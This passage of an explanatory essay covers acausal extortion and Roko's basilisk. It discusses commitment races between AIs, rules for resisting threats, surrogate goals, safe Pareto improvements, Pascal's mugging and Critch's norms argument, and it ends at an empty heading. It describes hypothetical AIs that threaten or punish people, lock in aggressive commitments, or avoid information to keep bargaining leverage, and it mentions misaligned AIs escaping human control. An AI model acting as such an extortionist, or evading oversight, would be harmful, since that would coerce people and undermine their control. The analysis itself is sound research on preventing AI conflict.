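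One proposed solution is for Alice to avoid finding out about Bob's commitment. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver won't swerve in response to the other driver throwing out the steering wheel. Similarly, an AI can decline to model a possible threatener until it has settled its own policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), relied on this idea. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Avoiding the information keeps Bob's commitment from influencing Alice, but it doesn't help her if Bob has also avoided finding out about hers.

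Agents could clash like this even if neither meant to threaten anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to resisting and heavily punishing bullies, but define bullying differently. One counts it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair deal, but they can give different results. Suppose the AIs are dividing ten acres of land, and the first can use all ten but the second can use only five. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets five acres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have used, so the first gets 6⅔ acres and the second 3⅓. If each AI has committed to the definition that favours it, they will claim 11⅔ acres in total and regard each other as bullies.

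Anthony DiGiovanni gives a similar example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). He works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before either sees the other's. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clashed, but each might fear that the other would exploit that promise by asking for more.

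Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early acts on an AI while it still knows little and may be less wise than it later becomes. He doubts that we can learn much about AIs from the fact that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. A person can't make a lifelong commitment on a whim, whereas an AI could just alter its code. Other agents might also find it easier to verify the AI's commitment and harder to retaliate. He presents this as a theoretical possibility, says he isn't certain it is a big problem, and describes his claims as weakly held.

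### Accepting an unfair demand five times in six

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing.

Suppose she thinks that $5 each is fair and he demands $6. She could always refuse, but then she would get nothing. If she always accepted, he would have every reason to demand $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. The refuser expects about 5/6 × $4 = $3.33, and on average the two of them lose about $1.67 of the pot. For a demand of *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, the probability is slightly below 5/*d*:

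| He demands | She accepts just under | He expects just under | She expects about | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Committing to a demand before the other player has decided doesn't help the person making it, because the other player accepts with the same probability whenever he committed. Yudkowsky explained this rule in his serial novel *planecrash*, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies it to threats. In its version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, a crash gives −100, and the fair payoff is 2 each. The post recommends swerving 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. That driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair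 payoff.

Under this rule, players will usually reach a deal even if they disagree about what is fair, but they need to agree about it to avoid the waste. If the demander sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share, he will keep asking for it, and they will lose the whole pot about one time in six. A commenter on the post warns that real disputes are far more complicated than splitting ten dollars, so following the rule could turn out almost as badly as never giving in. If players revised their idea of fairness whenever somebody turned them down, others could exploit them by turning them down often. According to the post, an adult dealing with aliens would probably not revise her idea of fairness.

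To calculate the probability, she also has to know what the demander stands to gain. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, the post advises her simply to refuse.

Repeated offers create another difficulty. Suppose he demands $9 of the $10, she accepts half the time, and whenever she refuses he offers an even split. He averages $7 and she averages $3. She could prevent this by refusing all later offers, but she would also lose good deals when he had an honest reason to improve his terms, such as learning that the goods were worth more to her than he had thought. Neither the post nor its commenters give a general way to tell the two situations apart.

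There is also a dispute about when the rule has its effect. In the LessWrong comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one commenter suggests that smart agents following logical decision theories would solve the problem this way. DiGiovanni answers that threatening somebody known to follow the rule would be irrational, but that the threatener may have committed earlier, while expecting a different policy. This is the Bob in the orchard table who commits without looking. A sensible response from Alice doesn't undo a commitment he made when he thought most people would pay.

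A critic in the original discussion argued that the other player could use the same trick one level up, by checking what his opponent considers fair and punishing her unless her answer matches his. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward attempts to be one level more sophisticated. It's reasonable to want a theory with that property, but his reply doesn't show that most superintelligences would end up with one.

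Wei Dai, the creator of updateless decision theory, said that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and had meant to describe properties that a solution should have. So the five-sixths rule is a good answer to one kind of demand, made by someone who can foresee the response, but nobody has yet extended it to commitment races in general.

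### Threateners that punish anyway

Kokotajlo distinguishes between exploiting an agent and harming her. Exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can use threats to exploit an agent who never gives in to them. But a threatener might still harm her, and she could end up worse off than if she had given in.

One way an agent that refuses threats can still be harmed is if the threatener makes a mistake. In 1984 Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him. The worker then changes his own character so that he visibly ignores all threats. This should free him, because threatening him is now pointless. But the man with the bomb briefly forgets about the change and makes his usual threat to get a coconut. The worker refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the worker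 to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. Followers of functional decision theory would reject the second conclusion, but they would still have to admit that the worker died because the other man forgot.

A threatener may also act out of spite. If he enjoys felling orchards, he may do it whether or not people pay, but Alice does worse by refusing only if he spares those who pay. If every complier would face a demand, the break-even formula for refusing (*r* < *td*/*L*) implies that refusing is still better in the orchard case as long as fewer than one in five refusers lose their trees.

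A threatener may also be *designed* to punish regardless. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises treating a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly like a person making the same threat. A commenter objects that drivers swerve to avoid a rolling boulder. If agents give way to boulders but not to threateners, threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. The author replies that an agent following a logical decision theory swerves for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling to make people swerve.

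That answer helps only if Alice can tell which kind of boulder it is. Suppose she will pay for protection against floods but never against people. Bob can then build a dam upstream, arrange for it to burst unless someone pays the dam's engineer, and make the danger look natural. If Alice stops paying whenever she suspects a person might be involved, she will lose the orchard to some real floods. Another commenter notes that companies already do a less dramatic version of this when they use customer service staff who lack the authority to change the terms, so a customer gains nothing by arguing.

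Kokotajlo expects most advanced agents to have defences against exploitation, which would make bullying wasteful and could lead others to gang up on the bully. Another participant in the discussion suspected that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would commit to making threats indiscriminately. Both points suggest that such agents would be rare, but neither provides an estimate of how rare, which is necessary to justify a policy of refusal when the possible loss is very large.

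### What would have happened otherwise

An agent told to refuse all threats needs a definition of a threat. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* showed that the border between threats and hard bargaining depends on the default, meaning what would have happened without the other party. Parfit proposed a different test for statements of the form "I will do X unless you comply." Such a statement is a warning if doing X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if it would be worse for both the speaker and the listener.

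Applying a crude version of the rule would soon cause problems. A commenter on the same post notes that a follower of a logical decision theory who ignored all threats might ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". On the commenter's definition this isn't a threat, because repossessing the house doesn't leave the bank worse off than if it had never given the warning. Similarly, a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that he can let the flat to someone who will.

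But a threatener can change what is in his interest. Suppose Bob buys a sawmill, so that felling Alice's orchard now earns him $500 instead of costing him $1,000. When he asks her for $10,000, he is promising to do what would benefit him anyway, so by Parfit's test he is giving her a warning. The post anticipates this and excludes cases where somebody has shaped himself, or another agent, to prefer the harmful act in order to influence people. Alice therefore has to know whether Bob bought the sawmill for the timber, which would make him an honest competitor, or to frighten people like her, which would make him an extortionist. She can't tell from his present costs and gains, because they are the same in both cases.

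Agents who have never met may have no shared history from which to answer such questions. The obvious default for two distant civilisations is that neither affects the other. But two AIs created in the same world will affect each other whatever happens, and nobody can observe what the world would have been like with only one of them. Each AI might sincerely choose a default that makes its own demands look like offers and the other's look like threats.

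An agent may still get a bad deal even when the default is clear. Suppose two AIs can produce 10 together and nothing separately, and one will cooperate only if it gets 9. Without that cooperation, the other would get zero, the same as it would have had on its own, so the demand doesn't count as a threat. An agent that refuses extortion but accepts every trade that leaves it better off will therefore take the remaining 1. To get more, it also needs a view about what share is fair, which brings back the disagreement about fairness.

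Kokotajlo suggested giving an AI a constraint against being exploited, with a classifier to recognise exploitation. He acknowledged that a clever opponent might look for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses. He thought this problem might not be hard to solve, because the AI could treat anything resembling such a trick as exploitation too. But a very broad classifier would also flag honest offers, and the AI would lose the gains from those trades.

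### A bad policy adopted early

An AI will have some policy towards threats before it has worked out the best one. Kokotajlo worries that developers will build AIs that follow causal decision theory or some other standard account of rationality, or that immature AIs will pick up such ideas themselves. An AI might already have committed itself by the time it could replace its policy with a better one.

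Such an agent might also see no reason to change. DiGiovanni, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, writes that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting, because an agent judges a proposed change by the standards it already has. Mistaken early beliefs could also last. For example, a young superintelligence might resolve to be stubborn because it expects most other agents to predict its behavior and give way. It might then avoid learning more about them, since that could weaken its bargaining position, and so miss the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

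Wei Dai thinks that humans are quite bad at dealing with threats. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, film heroes give in to villains, and many people obey empty threats. He fears that AIs trained on human judgement, or told to defer to it, would be about as easy to exploit. Exploiters might also take more from these AIs than human exploiters can take from people, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive, productive and reasonably content.

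Kokotajlo shares some of this concern but is more hopeful. He observes that most people would probably pay a ransom to free someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Societies of AIs might likewise develop and enforce norms. But this comparison is weaker for agents that cannot reach one another, since no police force can arrest a threatener in a distant part of the universe. He also thinks an AI could put off the problem by not thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had a better theory of bargaining. This would work only if its developers had left it free to wait.

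### Surrogate goals

Agents that can't reliably prevent threats might at least make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one way of doing this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

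An agent with a surrogate goal deliberately starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that threateners will aim at that instead. Suppose Alice hands her affairs to an AI steward and designs it to care about a certain scarecrow slightly more than it cares about the orchard. Burning the scarecrow would cost Bob $500, and felling the orchard would cost him $1,000. The steward is about equally likely to pay in either case, so he threatens the scarecrow. The table counts outcomes in thousands of dollars and by Alice's original values, under which the scarecrow is worthless:

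| | Steward pays | Steward refuses and Bob follows through | Average if it pays half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob threatens the orchard** | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −50, Bob −1 | Alice −30, Bob +4.5 |
| **Bob threatens the scarecrow** | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice 0, Bob −0.5 | Alice −5, Bob +4.75 |

Both do better on average when Bob threatens the scarecrow. A surrogate goal protects Alice from the worst result of a failed threat, but it doesn't stop extortion, because she still loses $10,000 whenever the steward pays.

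The main objection is that Alice has a reason to tell the steward never to pay for the scarecrow, since she knows it is worthless. But if Bob finds out that the steward won't pay, he will go back to threatening the orchard. So the steward has to really care about the scarecrow when it decides how much to concede. According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Alice commits to her demands first, she may make them too aggressive because she expects Bob to harm only the scarecrow.

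Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. As a precaution, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency where it couldn't reach any human. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for that case.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one changes how agents bargain so that they all end up better off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. The agents therefore don't first have to agree on a fair division.

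For example, two AIs could agree to simulate any war between them and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of some resource, and a real war would leave each with 10:

| Demands | If a clash leads to a real war | If a clash leads to a simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60, B settles for 40** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **Both demand 60** | 10 each | 50 each on average |

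For any given pair of demands, simulating the war is at least as good for both sides as fighting it, but the simulation may change what they demand. If A demands 60 and the war would be real, B accepts 40, because fighting would leave it with only 10. If the war is only simulated, B does better by demanding 60 too, which gets it 50. A then gets 50 instead of 60, so it won't agree to the simulation if it foresees this.

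DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the scheme, so B would have to keep settling for 40. "Foreknowledge independence" requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60 from everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of a simulated war. Demanding the extra 10 could start a real war with an AI that never agreed to simulations. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

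The parties could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, address this problem for agents that bargain through programs that can respond to one another's code. Their programs "renegotiate" by looking for a less harmful outcome if their original demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure a minimum payoff. This is the least that player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In effect, players never do worse than if they had given in completely. The paper proves that renegotiation can't guarantee them anything better.

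In the orchard game, Alice gives in completely by paying $10,000, and Bob by dropping his threat and getting nothing. A fallback that meets both minimums would be for Alice to give up $10,000 without Bob receiving it, and for Bob to leave the trees alone. Alice would lose $10,000 instead of $50,000. Bob would get no more than if he had dropped the threat, so the fallback doesn't reward him for making it. But it does save him the $1,000 he would have paid the loggers when the threat failed, so he has less reason not to try. DiGiovanni reports a related flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

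The guarantee has other conditions. The paper assumes that agents commit independently of one another, although DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument may not need this assumption. An agent must not expect agents who reject renegotiation to bargain harder against those who accept it. It must also be able to verify what the other agent would have done in response to different commitments, which is hard in acausal dealings because nobody can hand over code for inspection.

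Finding a safe Pareto improvement can be hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers three settings and gives efficient methods for determining whether one exists in some cases. It proves that other cases are NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large example in a reasonable time.

One reader of the 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that a hasty commitment, by an early AI or by the people in charge of it, could remove the option before anyone recognises its value. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, outside researchers at a workshop that February stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for clear mistakes. DiGiovanni has since published *Evals for "SPI-incompatible"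 behavior and reasoning* (2026), a guide to designing such tests. The agenda's evidence about existing models is still anecdotal. Its researchers have found them mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a good deal of background material.

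## Many possible threateners and very small probabilities

Alice has only Bob to worry about, and she knows what he wants, but someone who fears a future superintelligence doesn't know which of countless possible AIs people will build. For every AI that would punish them for not helping to create it, they can imagine another that would punish them for helping. The other AI might be a rival that wanted to exist in the first one's place, or one that discouraged extortion by punishing people who gave in to it. Unless they have reason to expect one kind more than the other, fear of punishment gives them no reason to help.

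Even if some AI would punish people, she would still need a reason to think that helping made her safer. So the many-threateners objection doesn't depend on showing that an AI would gain nothing by punishing her, or that she knows too little to be a target.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Philosophers of religion have argued about a very similar problem for centuries. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) held that people who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does, because they could gain an infinite reward and can lose only something finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* presents this as a calculation. If *p* is the probability that God exists, and *f* is the finite value of having believed in a God who doesn't, then betting on God is worth

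*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

as long as *p* is above zero. Betting against God is worth only something finite, so even a very doubtful person should bet on God.

The philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*. But this reply doesn't help an atheist much. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Craig Duncan considers one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Either religion then has infinite expected value, while atheism's expected value is still finite.

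Later critics therefore added gods who reward doubt. The "Professor's God" rewards people who humbly remain sceptical when they lack evidence, and punishes those who adopt a belief out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", whom Michael Martin imagined in 1983, who punishes people for betting on him. The AI that punishes people for helping has the same role in the argument about the basilisk.

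If such a god is possible at all, disbelief also has infinite expected value, and some critics conclude that it is as rational as belief. Duncan thinks this doesn't follow. He imagines drawing a marble from an urn that holds one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if the marble is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but any sensible person would take the ticket for black.

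To make the probabilities count, Duncan replaces the infinite reward with an enormous finite one, *H*. Belief is then the better bet only if

*p*(god who saves Christians) − *p*(god who saves sceptics) > *f*/*H*

where *f* now stands for what belief costs, on balance, in this life. Because *H* is enormous, the right side is almost zero, so the answer depends on which god is more probable. A critic of the wager therefore can't just point out that a god who saves sceptics is possible.

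Duncan still rejects the wager, because he thinks a believer can't show that the first probability is higher. The New Testament offers testimony for one god, and no scripture supports the other, but he doubts that testimony. This is partly because the Gospels contain inconsistencies and their authors wrote decades after events they hadn't witnessed, though he doesn't attempt a full assessment.

### The same calculation for threats

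Duncan's inequality carries over easily to AIs. Let *x* be the chance that a person will suffer a harm of size *H* if she doesn't help, and *y* the chance that she will suffer it if she does. Let *L* be what helping costs her, in the same units. On average she loses

if she doesn't help: *xH*

if she helps: *yH* + *L*

so helping pays only if

(*x* − *y*)*H* > *L*.

If *x* equals *y*, the left side is zero and she is never better off helping, however great the harm. Suppose there are three chances in a thousand that an AI will punish her for not helping, and three in a thousand that a different AI will punish her for helping. If the harm is 100,000, she expects to lose 300 if she does nothing. If she helps, she expects to lose the same 300 plus whatever she gives up to help. An AI that would punish her either way doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same amount to *x* and *y*.

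The chances don't have to match exactly, but the greater the harm, the closer they have to be. If helping costs 500 and the harm is 100,000, she should help only if *x* is more than half a percentage point higher than *y*. If the harm is a billion, a difference of more than one in two million is enough.

Some people imagine the harm as endless, which would make *H* infinite. This doesn't strengthen the case for helping, because as long as *x* and *y* are both above zero, her expected loss is infinite whatever she does. Comparing expected losses then gives her no reason to prefer either choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with toothbrushing. If people who brush their teeth and people who don't both have some chance of infinite bliss in heaven, the two habits have the same expected value, so on this reasoning there is no point in brushing.

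### Why the chances might not be equal

People who find the basilisk plausible answer that a superintelligence, unlike an arbitrary god, is something companies are trying to build, and that the demand people fear is already well known. One of them argued on LessWrong that the familiar basilisk is more of a "Schelling point" than its rivals, meaning an option so prominent that people who can't communicate may all settle on it. Many people have thought about an AI that punishes those who didn't help it, but very few have thought about one that punishes those who did.

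Acausal extortion can't influence people who don't foresee it, so an AI has more to gain from a threat that many people expect. That is a reason to doubt that *x* and *y* are exactly equal.

That reason is weak, though. The other user in the exchange pointed out that which AI comes to exist will depend on how development goes, and hardly at all on which imaginary AI was best known to people who understood little about the subject. The feared AI's origin on Earth doesn't set it apart either, because people would be building its rivals here too. Being foreseen doesn't set it apart, because anyone who has heard the many-threateners objection has also foreseen the opposite threat.

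The basilisk's defender also suggested that AIs with very different goals might act together, because they would all want to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Pascal's wager. If every god demanded the same core beliefs, and those were enough for salvation, the number of gods wouldn't matter. But as the other user replied, making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Donating to one laboratory would reduce the chances of every AI that its competitors might have built. The defender thought that two slightly different superintelligences might regard each other as nearly the same being, but that would unite only AIs that were already very similar.

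Some possible AIs might also care about people and not want anyone to be frightened into helping. The other user guessed that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, because developers who failed to give an AI such values could end up with almost any others. Nobody knows whether that is right, and working out whether *x* is higher than *y* would take a great many such guesses.

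Even so, suppose that *x* is higher by one in a million and that the harm is a billion. Then (*x* − *y*)*H* is 1,000, so by the inequality, helping is worthwhile whenever the sacrifice is smaller than that. Yudkowsky described the general difficulty in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007), three years before Roko's post. He thought the existence of many possible gods easily answered Pascal's original wager, because the infinite rewards could all cancel out. But if an AI calculated carefully with finite numbers, whatever tiny differences remained would determine its decisions.

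### What is wrong with the answer of 1,000

Nobody measured the harm of a billion. Whoever does the calculation can choose it, and if 1,000 isn't enough to justify helping, a trillion will give a million instead:

| *x* − *y* | Harm (*H*) | What the calculation recommends |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 billion | Pay up to 1,000 to help |
| One in a million | 1 trillion | Pay up to 1,000,000 to help |
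| Zero | Any finite amount | Pay nothing |
| Minus one in a million | 1 billion | Pay up to 1,000 to avoid helping |

In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an enormous number of people. The number has too many digits to write out even with every atom in the known universe, but a special notation can express it in a few symbols. Standard formalisations of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. The stranger can make his threat vastly worse without making that program much longer, so the threat's probability falls much more slowly than the harm grows.

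*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money later. Pascal sensibly trusts larger promises less. He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of bringing back ten times what is in the wallet, and a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

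Pascal may have erred by settling on a probability before he heard the size of the promise. Someone worrying about the basilisk does the same if she first admits that the difference between *x* and *y* could be one in a million, and then imagines the worst harm she can. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the more people someone claims to be able to affect, the less that claim should correlate with what the speaker can really do. Under such a rule, *x* − *y* would shrink as *H* grew. Yudkowsky later objected that the rule could stop people from believing they could affect vast numbers of others, even with overwhelming evidence. The rule also fits the basilisk imperfectly, because the feared harm would fall on one person.

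Readers of Yudkowsky's post also argued about whether the mugger's words make any difference. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the mugger might just as easily kill people because someone paid. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third replied that if the mugger came from outside the universe, facts about ordinary people might not apply to him, and if he didn't, he had already told an outrageous lie to get money.

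The basilisk's case is weaker than the mugger's because the demand came from Roko, not from a superintelligence. So there isn't even a doubtful promise or scripture to make the feared AI more likely than one that would do the opposite.

The calculation also works for demands that nobody takes seriously. For example, an AI might punish everybody who had ever eaten a plum. Nobody can prove that this is exactly as likely as an AI that punishes people who never ate one. With a large enough *H*, even a tiny difference in probability would make it seem prudent to give up plums, or to eat more of them, depending on which AI was more likely. Someone who accepted such arguments would keep changing her behavior to obey whoever had most recently proposed the largest *H*.

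Knowing nothing about *x* and *y* may not justify treating them as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that complete ignorance amounts to giving every possibility the same probability. A range might express ignorance better. If she can say only that *x* − *y* lies between minus one in a million and plus one in a million, then with a harm of a billion, helping is worth something between −1,000 and +1,000. This doesn't show that the threats cancel out, but the calculation gives her no reason to help, because she doesn't know whether helping would make her safer or put her in more danger.

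### The price of ignoring the mugger

Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but a general rule that implies this is hard to find. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer in 2007, though he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

One proposal is to put a ceiling on how good or bad any outcome can be. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal admits that his utility function is "unbounded", so enough happy days could outweigh anything. If the person worrying about the basilisk never counts a harm as worse than 1,000,000, a difference of one in a million makes helping worth at most 1. But the ceiling leads to strange choices when something terrible is likely. Suppose she rates one disaster at 999,000. A disaster a thousand times larger can't count for more than 1,000,000, so a 99.8% chance of it counts for at most 998,000. She would run that risk rather than accept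 the smaller disaster for certain. She also has to decide where to set the ceiling, and a ceiling of a billion would not change the original calculation.

She could instead ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. Some of Pascal's defenders exclude strange gods in a similar way. They first discard the hypotheses with too little evidence, then choose among the rest by their rewards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it seems irrational to dismiss even a very unlikely possibility if the stakes are high enough. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million danger on 100,000 separate occasions has about a 9.5% chance of suffering it at least once.

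A threshold might also rule out sensible acts, such as voting in a large election that a single vote is very unlikely to decide. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* defends work on existential risks by comparing it to voting. It adds that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, even when the probability isn't small. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is fairly likely can therefore dismiss the basilisk without dismissing that danger.

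A third approach is to distrust estimates that have no evidence behind them. Bayes's rule, which combines an estimate with what one believed beforehand, makes this precise. Suppose she believed beforehand that obeying strange demands is usually worth about nothing, give or take 10, and that the estimate of 1,000 has a likely error as large as the estimate itself. If both uncertainties follow the usual bell curve, her adjusted estimate is

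1,000 × 10² / (10² + 1,000²) ≈ 0.1.

If the threatened harm is a thousand times greater, the estimate rises to 1,000,000, but the likely error grows too, and the adjusted estimate falls to about 0.0001. Naming a larger number therefore makes the argument less persuasive, which is how most people react to the mugger.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on her earlier beliefs and on how large she takes the error to be. If she thought extreme values were fairly common, the adjusted estimate could be much higher. She might also react slowly to a real but unfamiliar danger, such as a new disease with poor early data.

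MacAskill said in an interview that every decision theory that avoids chasing tiny chances of enormous value has some other very counterintuitive implication, and that philosophers can formally prove there is a paradox. The general puzzle remains open, but a person worried about the basilisk doesn't have to solve it. In Bostrom's dialogue, paying makes the reward more likely if the mugger is honest, whereas she has no comparable reason to think that helping would reduce her risk. Of the three approaches, distrusting the estimate addresses her problem most directly, because *x* − *y* was a guess from the start.

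### Critch's argument from norms

Critch drew a more hopeful conclusion from the large number of possible agents. In 2023 he wrote that he had thought a good deal about acausal trade and proved relevant theorems, and that he believed no powerful information hazards about it survive clear and careful reasoning. He said he meant this to be comforting.

Stories about acausal trade usually involve one civilisation bargaining with one other. Critch thinks this is inefficient, because a civilisation could instead work out what a great many others would value, provide it, and be rewarded by all of them at once. It would also have some influence over what the others tolerated, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. The result would resemble a society with shared norms more than a series of private bargains, and its members could discover those norms by reasoning about what they could all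 accept.

He suggests that respect for boundaries is probably one of these norms. He defines a boundary as anything that roughly separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting one means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" is such a norm, but "copy each season's fashions" is not. On a much larger scale, a civilisation should get another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself.

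Critch therefore advises people to start with what beings in general could agree on, instead of fixating on a single counterparty who might treat them badly, as in stories about the basilisk. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. He also expects the norms to give civilisations time to work out what they endorse, since nobody would want rules that were impossible to discover in time.

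If he is right, this affects the sign of *x* − *y*. Extortion crosses a boundary in his sense, because the threatener interferes in someone's life without her consent. It is also wasteful, since both sides lose when a threatener follows through. Most agents in such a society would have reasons to discourage it, and some might act against an extortionist or cancel out its gains. Critch doesn't apply his argument to *x* − *y*, and it wouldn't produce a number, but it is a reason to doubt that the many agents who might care about her choice would, on balance, want her to give in.

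### Replies to Critch

Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations should end up with norms. Each could instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) and merge it with everyone else's. He couldn't tell whether norms or a merger was more likely.

Critch answered that a civilisation that agrees to merge is very vulnerable, because the result depends on how the functions are combined and on whether the other side has exaggerated its preferences. Suppose two agents have ten units to divide. The first values each unit at 1, and the second has altered itself to value each unit at 100. If they maximise the sum of their scores, the second agent gets all ten units. If they maximise the product, each gets five, so the exaggeration achieves nothing. Critch cited the researcher Scott Garrabrant's remark that adding is more like having no boundary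 between the agents and multiplying is more like having one. He concluded that agents need rules about boundaries before they can safely merge.

This answer shows that a merger would need some prior rules, but rules that protect two merging civilisations from each other wouldn't necessarily protect a third party with nothing to contribute to the merger.

Wei Dai also argued that humanity seems likely to lose control of its AIs and has no reason to think itself unusual. If so, most of the agents in this distant society might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and it would be even harder to guess what they would agree on. Another commenter expected the society to consist largely of aggressive expanders, because they would end up with the most resources. Critch's reply to Wei Dai dealt only with the question about merging. Misaligned AIs might still want rules against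 extortion, since they could be extorted too, but that is much less to hope for than a society that shares ordinary human values.

Critch acknowledged in the essay that the norms don't solve the problem of making AI safe. He strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, and noted that humans often fail to follow them too. He also agreed with a commenter that humanity was too unprepared for such norms to have much effect on how it fared when advanced AI arrived. His argument therefore can't guarantee that a particular superintelligence built on Earth would respect anyone's boundaries, though an AI that ignored the norms would still need a reason to punish anyone.

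He also gave little argument for boundaries, saying that he couldn't fully explain which values would become norms. A later reviewer of the essay thought the idea was somewhat plausible but far from clear, and had seen little compelling mathematics to support it. The reviewer added that the norms might reflect facts about the universe that humans don't yet know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason, in which case people are breaking an important rule without realising it.

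The same reviewer questioned whether strong agents would have to respect weak ones. The usual reason to treat others well is that they will reciprocate, but an agent with little to fear from others needs their goodwill less. Humans might not be advanced enough to count as members of the society, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as agents who break its rules. Another commenter observed that humans currently have very little to offer the society.

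Critch's argument does not clearly resolve this, so it protects humans less than it would protect a civilisation that could bargain with other civilisations as an equal. Still, humans know too little about such agents to be good targets for acausal extortion.

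## Why the worry persists and what is advised

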